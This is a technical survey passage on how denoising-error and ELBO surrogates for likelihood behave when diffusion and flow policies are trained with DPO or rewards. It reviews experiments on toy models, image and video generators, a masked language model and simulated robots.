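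The last column should be zero in exact arithmetic. It reaches 2.3 in 32 dimensions, so much of the 3.0 beside it probably comes from coarse numerical integration and few samples. That error is as large as many DPO margins, so the test is of limited use for evaluating a single pair.

The errors of the ordinary loss also look worse than they would be for DPO. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with the same cutoff, the ordinary loss plus the entropy term differs from the negative log-likelihood by $0.285a^2 - 1.127$. The average error is −0.84, close in size to the 0.80 in the table, but the constant term is the same for every action, so it cancels in a preference margin. Han, Sun and Lin don't report how much of their error is constant in this way. DPO depends only on the error in the difference between two actions' log-likelihoods, which could be well below 19 in 32 dimensions.

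### Online training with rewards

In a second set of experiments, Han, Sun and Lin trained the fitted models further with rewards. In each round the model generates samples, and a reward function scores them between 0 and 1 by their distance from a target point. The update raises the surrogate likelihood of samples that scored above their group's average and lowers that of the others. It replaces the true probability ratio between the current model and an earlier version with $\rho$, the exponential of the fall in denoising loss since that version.

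| | 1D | 2D mixture | 32D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 48 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Final reward | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.910 |
| Error in log-ratio to the starting model | 7.900 | 1.570 | 1,383 |
| Error in log-ratio to the previous round | 0.468 | 0.046 | 2.617 |

The models learned the task while the surrogate log-ratio to the starting model became badly wrong. The error is easiest to judge in one dimension, where a reward of 0.995 means that the samples lie within about 0.045 of the target on average. If the samples are roughly Gaussian, their true log-ratio to the starting mixture averages about 3, so the error of 7.9 is larger than the true value. Part of the error arises because the spread of the samples has fallen below the cutoff.

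The figure of 1,383 is good evidence of a severe mismatch, but it doesn't reliably measure the mismatch's exact size. In the 32-dimensional online runs, the estimated residuals grew to around $10^9$, which Han, Sun and Lin report as a failure of their estimator, not as evidence for or against the theorem. The log-ratio error doesn't use those residuals, but it relies on a numerical likelihood for the same network.

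Clipping helps explain how learning can succeed with such ratios. For a sample with advantage $A$, the usual clipped objective is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,A\big).$$

Once the ratio passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the sample stops contributing a gradient. The one- and two-dimensional runs used $\epsilon_c = 10^{-5}$, so a change of 0.001% was enough to reach the limit. Training then depends mostly on the direction in which each sample's denoising loss changes at the start of a round, and very little on whether the ratio is accurate. DPO has no such limit, so an error in the surrogate margin changes how long a pair influences the policy.

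The score-calibrated weight measured likelihood better in fitted models but was often worse for training. It reached a reward of 0.998 in one dimension but only 0.713 on the two-dimensional mixture and 0.209 in 32 dimensions, although it did slightly better than the ordinary weight on the banana distribution. Han, Sun and Lin attribute the poorer results to noise, because the weight magnifies errors close to the finished sample. The same difficulty could arise if the weight were used for DPO on robot action chunks.

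### When the reference is frozen or refreshed

The ratio can compare the current model with the previous round, with the starting model, or with a moving average of earlier models. Han, Sun and Lin varied this choice and counted the configurations that reached a reward of 0.90. A moving-average decay of 0 replaces the reference every round, and a decay of 1 keeps it fixed at the starting model. The last column comes from separate runs with a frozen reference and no clipping.

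| Setting | Clip limit | Decay 0 | Decay 0.5 | Decay 0.9 | Frozen | Frozen, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D | $10^{-5}$ | 2/2 | 0/2 | not run | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| 2D | $10^{-5}$ | 4/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 4/6 |
| 4D to 32D | 0.05 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Small images | 0.05 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/2 |

With clipping fixed, the frozen reference failed in all 18 configurations, but without clipping it passed in seven (last column). This weakens the explanation that the surrogate is useful only near its reference, so that training breaks down as the policy moves away from a frozen one.

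A tight clip prevents a model from moving far from a frozen reference, whether or not the ratio is accurate. The rewards fit this explanation, since the one-dimensional starting mixture would score about 0.21 and the runs with a frozen reference and the tight clip ended at 0.24 and 0.28, so they had barely moved. The frozen runs in 4 to 32 dimensions failed even without clipping, but their configuration also capped the log-ratio at 2, which may have limited their movement in the same way. All the sweeps used a single random seed. They show that refreshing the reference works well with clipped updates, but they give only weak evidence against a frozen reference in DPO.

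Refreshing the reference makes the surrogate more accurate but weakens the anchor to the starting model. The surrogate then compares policies that are close together, and its errors in the table are 17 to more than 500 times smaller than when the reference is the starting model. But the objective limits only the movement within each round. Many small steps can still take the policy far from the starting model, and the surrogate can't reliably measure the total distance. Wu and colleagues face the same tradeoff with their robot policy.

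A moving average is a compromise, and in 4 to 32 dimensions a decay of 0.5 did best. Another option is to refresh the reference used in the ratio and anchor the policy separately. In the higher-dimensional and image runs, Han, Sun and Lin added a penalty on the squared difference between the current velocity field and the starting one. In two dimensions, three runs without this penalty produced infinite or undefined values, while no runs with it did. The penalty doesn't require a likelihood, and it would also penalize a rotation that leaves the actions unchanged. However, it can restrict harmless changes to the field, and its size doesn't translate directly into a KL divergence between the policies.

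### Watching the gap grow

Jiang and colleagues tested their double-drift argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. It fills two masked positions with the letter A or B, one at a time and in random order. The output AA can therefore arise in two ways, depending on which position is filled first. If these routes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\log\pi(\mathrm{AA}) = \log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ELBO}(\mathrm{AA}) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2}{2}.$$

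The ELBO equals the log-likelihood only when both routes are equally probable. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.40 and training changes them to 0.79 and 0.01. The ELBO of the output AA falls by 1.5, so a method that penalises AA by lowering its ELBO would appear to have worked, even though AA is exactly as likely as before.

Jiang and colleagues compared Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), the ELBO-based method from McAllister and colleagues, with Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG), a method from Wang and colleagues that uses an upper bound for bad outputs. (Lyu and colleagues use the name FPO for a different method.) They started from a gap of zero, gave AB and BB a higher reward than AA and BA, and trained for 1,500 steps.

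The gap grew substantially under FPO. It grew less under SPG but was still considerable. All gradients were calculated exactly, so sampling noise can't be the cause. This is the clearest demonstration that training on a surrogate can loosen a bound that was tight at the start, and it confirms the first half of the double-drift argument. The reported curves show the size of the gap but not how far the surrogate gradient turned away from the true one.

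### Closing the gap with the policy's own samples

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, DiPOD, alternates between two stages. In the first, called self-distillation, a frozen copy of the current policy generates actions, and the policy is trained to maximise the ELBO on them. Because the policy is learning to reproduce itself, its behaviour should stay the same while the gap closes. The second stage takes ordinary reward-based steps and then replaces the frozen copy.

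They prove that if self-distillation ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible ELBO, the policy's KL divergence from the frozen copy plus the average gap is at most $\varepsilon$. A small gap also guarantees a nearly correct gradient, because the squared length of a smooth, nonnegative function's gradient is at most a constant times the function's value. The gradient error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof assumes that the network can represent its current policy with zero gap.

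Running self-distillation to completion before every update would be slow. The practical version adds a small ELBO term to each reward-based step, computed on the same samples and regardless of their reward. Its average effect follows from $\mathrm{ELBO} = \log\pi_\theta - D_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla D_\theta] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla D_\theta].$$

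The middle term is zero because total probability is always one. On the policy's own samples, the added term therefore reduces the gap and does not favour any action on average. In the two-letter model, it limited the gap for both FPO and SPG.

Jiang and colleagues then applied the practical version to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked-text language model with eight billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy was 16.8% before training, 12.5% after training with plain FPO, and 75.4% after training with FPO and the added term. Adding the term to SPG raised accuracy from 52.0% to 80.1% on Countdown and from 25.1% to 97.6% on Sudoku. Gains on two sets of mathematics problems were 2.2 percentage points or less.

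The large gains depend on answer length and on the weight of the ELBO term. They come from answers of 256 tokens. At 128 and 512 tokens, plain SPG did better than SPG with the ELBO term on both Countdown and Sudoku, for example 68.8% against 44.5% on Countdown at 128. On Countdown with SPG, a weight of 0.05 gave 80.1%, but 0.03 gave 55.5% and 0.07 gave 52.7%, little better than without the term. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that results differ substantially between random seeds, and they kept the seeds fixed. The true likelihood of a long answer also can't feasibly be computed in a model of this kind, so the language experiments can't confirm that a smaller gap caused the improvement.

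### Simulated humanoid motion

The robot experiment builds on FPO++, the method of *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, which changes FPO in two ways. It computes a separate ratio for each draw of time and noise, so each draw is clipped individually. For actions with a negative advantage, it replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon_c}(\rho-1)^2 .$$

When $A$ is negative, this objective is highest at $\rho = 1-\epsilon_c$. Ordinary clipping only stops lowering the ratio at that point, but the penalty also raises it again if it falls further. This limits how much training can raise the denoising loss of a bad action in one round, a limit that plain DPO lacks for its rejected action.

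Jiang and colleagues used FPO++ to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow six recorded human motions, including dancing and running. They started with a randomly initialized policy and added one self-distillation stage, in which the untrained policy learned to reproduce its own random actions. They then ran FPO++ unchanged. The added stage took about a minute and a half of a roughly four-hour run. In all six tasks, rewards rose faster than with FPO++ alone, and the robot tracked the motion for longer.

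This suggests that starting with an accurate bound helps, but the test leaves out most of DiPOD. The bound was not tightened again after reward training began, so the experiment doesn't test whether repeated distillation prevents drift. It also doesn't include a comparison with another warm-up of the same length, which might have helped just by giving the network better initial weights.

### What changes with stored preference pairs

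All of these experiments train policies on numerical rewards for actions the policies have just generated, not on preference pairs. These rewards provide a source of correction that offline DPO lacks. The results show that reward-based training can create a gap, but not how much of a DPO margin comes from that gap.

Han, Sun and Lin's two-dimensional models would be suitable for measuring this. A researcher could draw pairs from a known distribution, train with the Flow-DPO loss and split the final margin into the part due to likelihoods and the part due to residuals. Full-sized robot policies are harder to test. Han, Sun and Lin judged likelihood calculations inaccurate and prohibitively compute-intensive for their image models, which have 784 and 3,072 dimensions, and a chunk of 1,000 numbers falls between those sizes. Occasionally checking a few pairs would still take much less computation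 than using exact likelihoods in every update. With 160 steps and one random projection per step, checking 100 pairs under both policies takes 64,000 Jacobian products, though the noise would have to be reduced by averaging.

Self-distillation could be added to offline DPO without a robot or a reward, because the policy can generate new action chunks for the stored observations. An ELBO term on the stored corrections would instead be ordinary imitation and change the policy, since the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero only over the policy's own samples. However, self-distillation tightens the bound mainly on actions the policy produces often, so the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood could still grow on rejected motions that the policy rarely produces.

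## Evidence from image and video generators

Researchers who train large image and video models with Diffusion-DPO track denoising errors, the probabilities of single denoising steps, and quality scores for the finished outputs, because exact likelihoods take too much compute. They can use these measurements to detect that training has gone wrong, but not to determine how much of a preference margin came from the exact likelihoods and how much from the gap between those likelihoods and their surrogates.

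### A video model that improved and then collapsed

In *SDPO*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Diffusion-DPO to train CogVideoX-2B, a text-to-video model, on 10,000 pairs of videos that people had ranked. They measured quality with VBench, which covers 16 aspects of a video, including smooth motion and agreement with the prompt. The model scored 80.91 before training and 81.16 after 500 steps, but its score fell to 67.28 after 1,000 steps. The model had generated both videos in each pair, so data from an unfamiliar source can't explain the collapse.

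Yang and colleagues also plotted the probabilities the model gave to individual denoising steps on preferred and rejected videos. They number the steps from 0 (the finished video) to 1,000 (pure noise). Between steps 0 and 100, both probabilities often fell. Between 500 and 600, the curves were stable, and the preferred videos had the higher probability. Between 900 and 1,000, both probabilities rose but stayed close together.

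These probabilities are not an independent check on the surrogate. The paper defines an importance weight $w_k$, which is the probability of a step under the model divided by its probability under the forward process $q$. If both have the same variance, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log w_k] = -\,\omega_k\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\|^2,$$

which is the weighted denoising error from the Diffusion-DPO derivation with its sign reversed. When step probabilities fall on preferred videos, the model is therefore denoising those videos worse. The curves confirm that this happens during training, at least at low noise, but they don't settle whether the model became less likely to generate the preferred videos.

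### Which noise levels cause trouble

Yang and colleagues say training is unstable at steps 0 to 100 because the forward process is a poor substitute for the model's own denoising there, and because the samples resemble pure noise, which makes the gradients erratic. The second reason conflicts with their own numbering, in which these steps contain very little noise. Another explanation is that the variance of a denoising step is small near the finished video, so even a small prediction error greatly lowers the step's probability. Training with a constant weight does little to prevent such errors.

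When Diffusion-DPO was trained only on the noise levels at steps 400 to 700, where the importance weight was above 0.9, its scores were higher and more stable, but the model still collapsed eventually. Training on the other noise levels therefore made results worse, but it can't be the only cause of the collapse.

At high noise levels, the problem seems to be a weak preference signal. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* measured how often the implicit reward ranked the preferred image higher on 5,000 held-out pairs, for a model trained with a periodically updated reference. Accuracy was lowest at high noise and did not rise much above 65% at any noise level. Some errors are unavoidable because people disagree about images, but a large training margin does not mean the model ranks new pairs reliably.

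The two papers recommend different remedies. Yang and colleagues favour the middle steps, while the other paper samples the noisiest steps more often and gives them a larger weight. That change lowered quality scores when added to plain Diffusion-DPO and helped only when combined with reference updates. The evidence doesn't establish one best range of noise levels, even for images.

### Preferred samples from another source

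Yang and colleagues ran a second test, closer to learning from an operator's corrections. They took the preferred videos from HunyuanVideo, a much stronger generator, and the rejected ones from CogVideoX-2B. The model being trained would rarely have produced the preferred videos itself. The step probabilities of preferred and rejected videos fell together, with little separation early in training, and the importance weights were lower than those for the model's own samples.

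They attribute the unstable training to the mismatch between these videos and the model's own distribution. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the low weights can't establish it because they mostly measure how badly the model denoises the videos. The pairs also differed more in quality than ordinary pairs.

Preferred samples can also be worse than what the model already produces, because a preference label only records which of two samples is better. Training on such samples can make a strong model worse. In their Linear-DPO paper, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching image model, on three preference datasets and scored the results with HPSv3, a model trained to predict human preferences. Before preference training, the generator scored 12.18. Diffusion-DPO lowered this to 11.59 with pairs from older generators, but raised it to 13.27 with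 a filtered set of images mostly from recent ones.

*FlowCPO* also compares pairs that the reference model generated with pairs from other sources. Its proposed method scored higher than Flow-DPO on the model's own pairs. Results were mixed on the outside pairs, where simply imitating the preferred images gave better scores on several reward models.

### Longer training and a moving reference

Updating the reference during training can cause a runaway increase in denoising error. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced the reference with the current model every 32 steps. Each replacement makes the two models identical, so the margin should return to zero. Yet the margins grew during training, so later 32-step stretches must have changed the errors more than earlier ones did. The prediction errors also grew,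 until the model diverged and image quality fell. More frequent replacement made this worse.

The researchers explain that when the reference is close to the model, the model must change its errors more aggressively to gain the same margin. The loss supports this explanation. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ would shrink with a frozen reference, but each replacement of the reference resets it, while the push away from rejected samples keeps growing with their denoising errors.

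To limit the divergence, the researchers stopped updating the reference once it had moved too far from the original model. They measured the distance with

$$T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{init}})\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps and the average runs over noised copies of preferred images. They call this an approximate KL divergence between the two models, but it is really the increase in weighted denoising error on preferred images. Unlike a true KL divergence, this measure becomes negative if the model denoises the preferred images better than before, and it can stay near zero while the model changes elsewhere.

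It still worked as a stopping rule. With the limit in place, the updated reference raised the average PickScore, another predicted human-preference score, from 21.36 for plain Diffusion-DPO to 21.88. By the same measure, plain Diffusion-DPO had stayed close to the original model. The images therefore improved when the model moved a limited distance from the original, though unrestricted movement ruined them.

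Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they used a moving average of the trained model as the reference. Decay factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per step, which average over roughly the last 10 and 100 steps, did worse than a fixed reference. A factor of 0.995, which averages over about 200 steps, did best.

Collecting new samples does not necessarily stop the deterioration. Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds in which the model generated new videos for 3,000 prompts, a fixed reward model ranked them, and training continued for 20 epochs. Diffusion-DPO got worse over the rounds. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and drift, but the experiment doesn't separate errors in the reward model from errors in the likelihood surrogate.

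### Lower β and higher learning rates

A smaller $\beta$ should let the model move further from the reference. Yang and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B with Diffusion-DPO and found that scores were best near $\beta = 1$, slightly lower at 10, and below the untrained model's at very small values. The run that collapsed at 1,000 steps used $\beta = 2$, which is close to the best value, so an extreme $\beta$ did not cause the collapse.

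*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, which proposes DMPO, also reports that scores rise and then fall as $\beta$ increases. However, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports that lowering Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed PickScore only from 21.36 to 21.26. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ lowered PickScore much more, to 19.75. Before preference training, the model scores about 20.7 in two of the other papers.

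These tests don't isolate the effect of a weaker anchor to the reference. Li and colleagues point out that $\beta$ controls both the size of the gradient and how soon it fades. Lowering $\beta$ makes the initial gradient smaller but lets it last longer, and the outcome also depends on the optimiser and the number of steps. Training with a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ may look stable mainly because the model hardly changes.

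### What the proposed repairs show

Yang and colleagues propose two fixes based on the importance weight. DPO-C&M (clipping and masking) clips the weight to a range around 1, then multiplies the loss at each noise level by it. SDPO (importance-sampled DPO) rescales the margin using the inverse of the weight. At 1,000 steps, Diffusion-DPO scored 67.28, DPO-C&M 81.46 and SDPO 81.68. People who compared videos for 200 prompts ranked SDPO first 67% of the time and DPO-C&M 29%.

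The repairs clearly prevented the collapse within 1,000 steps, but the reason is less clear. Clipping keeps the weight above a positive minimum, so DPO-C&M reduces the influence of the unreliable steps without removing them. The SDPO paper multiplies the margin by the inverse weight in the main text but divides by it in the appendix, which would have the opposite effect. Both methods also used $\beta = 0.02$ instead of 2, but the lower $\beta$ alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since very small values hurt plain Diffusion-DPO.

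Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the log-sigmoid, arguing that its gradient fades once the preferred and rejected samples are well separated. In their view, this suits language models, but an image model trained by regression needs small updates over a long period. Linear-DPO therefore replaces the factor $\sigma(-m)$ with $0.5 - 0.2m$, limited to between 0.01 and 1. It also stops multiplying the gradient by $\beta$ and uses the moving-average reference.

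The linear factor doesn't keep the updates as strong as this argument suggests. It is slightly larger than the sigmoid factor at margins between 0 and about 1.8, but smaller between about 1.8 and 4.6. At a margin of 3, it is already at its minimum of 0.01, while the sigmoid factor is still 0.047. The longer-lasting updates may come more from the moving reference and from a smaller coefficient on the difference in errors, which was 250 or 500 instead of the roughly 2,500 common with Diffusion-DPO. The linear form scored best in a comparison of four such functions, but raising the minimum too far made the images worse, so continued pressure to widen the margin can also be harmful.

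The DMPO paper shows that, under idealised conditions, Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL divergence, which encourages a model to cover everything the ideal policy might produce. DMPO instead uses the reverse divergence, which encourages the model to concentrate on the best outputs. With the setting used in the experiments, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.99/0.01)$, about 4.6, but it is only 0.01 higher at an infinite margin, so there is very little pressure to undo an overshoot. The margin also consists of the same denoising errors as before, and the model can still reach 4.6 by changing the likelihood gap.

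*FlowCPO* classifies Flow-DPO as an implicit reverse-KL method, whereas the DMPO paper classifies Diffusion-DPO as a forward-KL method. These labels are based on different idealised objectives, and higher image scores can't show which label explains the training failures.

The more useful part of *FlowCPO* for surrogate exploitation concerns the rejected samples. Without the log-sigmoid, the Flow-DPO loss subtracts the denoising error on rejected samples and can fall without limit. FlowCPO adds two squared errors instead. If $\bar v$ is the velocity predicted by a moving-average copy of the model, $v_\theta$ the trained model's velocity and $b$ a positive constant, the method fits

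$$(1-b)\,\bar v + b\,v_\theta \ \text{ to preferred samples}, \qquad (1+b)\,\bar v - b\,v_\theta \ \text{ to rejected samples}.$$

For a single noised copy of a rejected sample with target velocity $u$, the second error is zero when

$$v_\theta - u = \Big(1+\frac{1}{b}\Big)(\bar v - u).$$

With $b = 1$, the loss therefore pushes the model to double its velocity error on that sample, but no further. Plain DPO has no such limit on how far it pushes the model away from rejected samples. However, the limit moves as the copy follows the model, and no KL penalty keeps either of them close to the original.

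When trained on pairs generated by the reference model, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, and Flow-DPO scored 0.81. On rendering legible text, FlowCPO scored 0.87 and Flow-DPO scored 0.74. These gains are consistent with FlowCPO having a safer loss, but quality scores alone don't show that less surrogate exploitation caused them.

### Preference scores improve despite the surrogate

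The crude surrogate has still produced many successful models. Li and colleagues report these HPSv3 scores on a common set of prompts:

| Image model | Before training | Imitation | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.71 | 4.73 | 4.38 | 5.25 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.66 | 6.01 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 7.17 | 6.97 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Diffusion-DPO improved all three models. On the two stronger ones, imitating the preferred images alone lowered the score, so the comparison with rejected images must have helped. The DMPO paper reports similar gains from Diffusion-DPO, whose images scored higher on PickScore than those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 73.2% of one set of prompts. People who judged images for 100 prompts preferred DMPO's images to those from the original model and the other methods.

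These results indicate that training changed more than the likelihood gap. The models' outputs also changed, usually in the direction people wanted. But both papers evaluated the best-performing checkpoint of each of their own models, so the scores show that training produced a good model at some point and don't rule out a later collapse like the one in CogVideoX-2B. PickScore also favours these models because its developers trained it on the same collection of human choices that supplied many of the training pairs.

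### What carries over to robots

Training can raise the denoising loss on preferred samples, especially when they come from outside the model. This is the most relevant finding for robots because an operator's correction is such a sample, and Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their robot policy under plain DPO. The runaway errors with a moving reference are less relevant because Wu and colleagues replace their reference only after a full round of training and data collection, not every few dozen steps.

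Restricting training to the middle noise levels may suit robots less well than video. A difference of a few millimetres between a correction and a failure may be visible only at the lowest noise levels, where training on CogVideoX-2B was least stable. An error at those levels might blur a texture in a video, but it could make a robot move a plug off its socket.

Quality scores also carry over poorly to robot policies. An image model starts each image from new noise and a given prompt, so a flaw in one image doesn't affect the next, whereas a robot's actions change what it observes later. If each action chunk had a 1% chance of a serious error, independent of the others, a task of 20 chunks would have at least one such error 18% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because a small mistake can put the robot in a state where the policy performs worse. Feedback can also help, since the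 policy observes the result and may correct the mistake. Which effect is stronger depends on how the policy acts in states slightly off the demonstrated path, which scores for separate images or videos don't measure.

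## Evidence from simulated robots

In simulation, policies can carry out whole tasks, so researchers can measure how preference training affects success rates as well as denoising losses. The most direct test of the surrogate is in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which compares diffusion policies trained on ranked pairs using the paper's own method, FKPD, with ones trained using the Diffusion-DPO loss. On three of six tasks, the policy performed worse after Diffusion-DPO than before preference training.

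### The FKPD objective

FKPD starts with behaviour cloning on a dataset $D$ that has no preference labels. It then learns from pairs of segments, which are stretches of recorded behaviour, 64 steps long in the experiments. The probability of a segment $\tau$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities at the recorded states. The stated aim is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

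DPO's objective has the two policies in the opposite order, which is called the reverse KL. The forward KL used here averages over what the reference does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathrm{const} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta(\tau)].$$

If the reference imitates the dataset $D$ well, segments from $D$ can replace samples from the reference. The penalty then becomes the behaviour-cloning loss on the whole dataset.

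For the reward term, Shan and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\beta$. The best policy is then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the usual DPO algebra gives a loss with no reference policy, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\log\pi_\theta(\tau^w) - \log\pi_\theta(\tau^l)]\big)$. They add the imitation penalty afterwards, so the combined loss, unlike the DPO loss, is not derived from its stated objective.

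Shan and colleagues then replace the log-likelihoods in the pairwise loss with denoising errors, as Wallace and colleagues did, and likewise use forward noise instead of the policy's own denoising chains. They give two reasons for trusting this approximation: behaviour cloning has already trained the policy to undo the forward noise, and the penalty keeps the policy from moving far. The second reason is stronger here than for an operator's corrections, because both segments of every pair come from the dataset that the penalty covers.

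Finally, they move the penalty inside the log-sigmoid, which makes its weight easier to tune:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FKPD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w - e^l) + \lambda\,\bar e_D - b\big]\Big).$$

Here $e^w$ and $e^l$ are the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected segments, $\bar e_D$ is the average error over the dataset, and $b$ is a constant.

### What forward and reverse KL penalise

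Suppose the reference policy passes an obstacle on the left 49.5% of the time and on the right 49.5%, and in the remaining 1% takes a path that no demonstrator used. One trained policy almost stops taking the right-hand route. Another keeps both routes but takes an undemonstrated path half the time.

| Trained policy | Left | Right | Undemonstrated | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
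| Gives up one route | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Strays from the data | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The forward KL mainly penalises losing behaviour that the reference had, while the reverse KL mainly penalises adding behaviour that the reference almost never showed. A policy that puts half its probability on undemonstrated paths but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions can never have a forward KL above $\log 2$. If the reference took undemonstrated paths only 0.01% of the time, this policy's forward KL would be 0.69, but its reverse KL would be 3.9.

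This seems to contradict Shan and colleagues, who prefer the forward KL because it prevents actions unlike those in the data. But their argument concerns the loss that Diffusion-DPO uses in practice. The reference errors in that loss contain no trainable weights, so they only shift the margin and can't stop the errors on both segments from rising. The reverse KL itself would penalise such actions, but estimating it requires sampling from the policy during training, which offline DPO does not do. The forward KL needs only recorded data, so it can remain in the loss as an explicit term.

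Shan and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, with a reward that increases along the diagonal. Diffusion-DPO produced many high-reward samples outside the data, and FKPD produced few. However, the exact optimum of the reverse-KL objective can also produce samples outside the data. It shifts the centre of each component of width $w$ by $w^2/\beta$ along the diagonal, which is 2.5, or five widths, when $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The samples outside the data are therefore not enough to show that the surrogate failed.

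### Success on simulated tasks

The main experiments used MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The data came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and a second trained agent produced the labels by estimating how far each segment fell short of good behaviour. One version of the data contains every pairing of 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million pairs. The other contains 10,000 pairs made from 20,000 segments, each used once.

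The strongest baseline was Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a DPO-like method that trains a Gaussian policy. A Gaussian policy's likelihood is easy to compute exactly, so CPL needs no surrogate. Shan and colleagues report these success rates, in percent, over three random seeds:

| Task | CPL, all pairs | FKPD, all pairs | CPL, single pairs | FKPD, single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 80.0 | 77.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
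| Button Press | 24.5 | 34.7 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Door Open | 80.0 | 87.7 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| Drawer Open | 83.6 | 90.0 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| Plate Slide | 61.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 66.3 |
| Sweep Into | 70.4 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

FKPD outperforms the simpler policy trained with exact likelihoods by about four percentage points on average with all pairs and three with single pairs. A diffusion policy trained with a surrogate can therefore match or beat a simpler policy trained with exact likelihoods. The comparison doesn't isolate any performance loss from the surrogate, because the two methods also use different kinds of policy.

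Results were more mixed on D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated control tasks. Shan and colleagues claim that FKPD beat CPL on five of six walking and running datasets, but in their reported scores it was ahead on four. These runs used a learned critic to filter out poor actions, so the scores don't measure preference training alone. CPL was well ahead on two tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen (76.3 against 53.1 and 75.1 against 56.5), and FKPD led on two kitchen tasks.

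### Removing the imitation term

The ablation is more informative about the surrogate, because all three methods train a diffusion policy with denoising errors. The figures give the percentage change in success rate or return relative to the cloned policy:

| Task | FKPD | Diffusion-DPO | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Drawer Open | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Button Press | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
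| Walker2d | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

Shan and colleagues also tracked the denoising errors on Drawer Open and Walker2d. With no penalty, the errors rose sharply on both preferred and rejected segments. Both rose noticeably under Diffusion-DPO but little under FKPD. Under Diffusion-DPO, the preferred segment still had the lower error in a growing share of pairs. On Walker2d, the policy therefore ranked more pairs correctly by the surrogate while its return fell by 89%.

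Shan and colleagues interpret the rising errors as falling likelihoods. The errors alone don't establish this, because the likelihood gap may also have changed. The drop in return rules out a completely harmless change, such as the rotation of a Gaussian policy. It is still unclear how much of the margin came from likelihood displacement and how much from surrogate exploitation.

These simulated robots would be a good place to test this. Hopper has three action dimensions and Walker2d has six, so computing likelihoods for a deterministic version of the sampler would take far less computation than for an action chunk of 1,000 numbers.

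The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction, because FKPD has an imitation term on the whole dataset and Diffusion-DPO has none. The comparison doesn't include a version of Diffusion-DPO with the same imitation term, which would show whether the reference errors do any harm.

### How close FKPD is to imitation

The reported settings suggest that imitation does even more of the work than the loss implies. On most MetaWorld tasks, Shan and colleagues used $\beta = 500$, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. The errors they plot for Drawer Open lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so the penalty alone lowers the argument of the log-sigmoid by at least 100. Unless the rejected segment's error exceeds the preferred one's by more than 0.2, the log-sigmoid is then almost a straight line, and the loss is close to

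$$\beta\big[(e^w - e^l) + \lambda\,\bar e_D\big].$$

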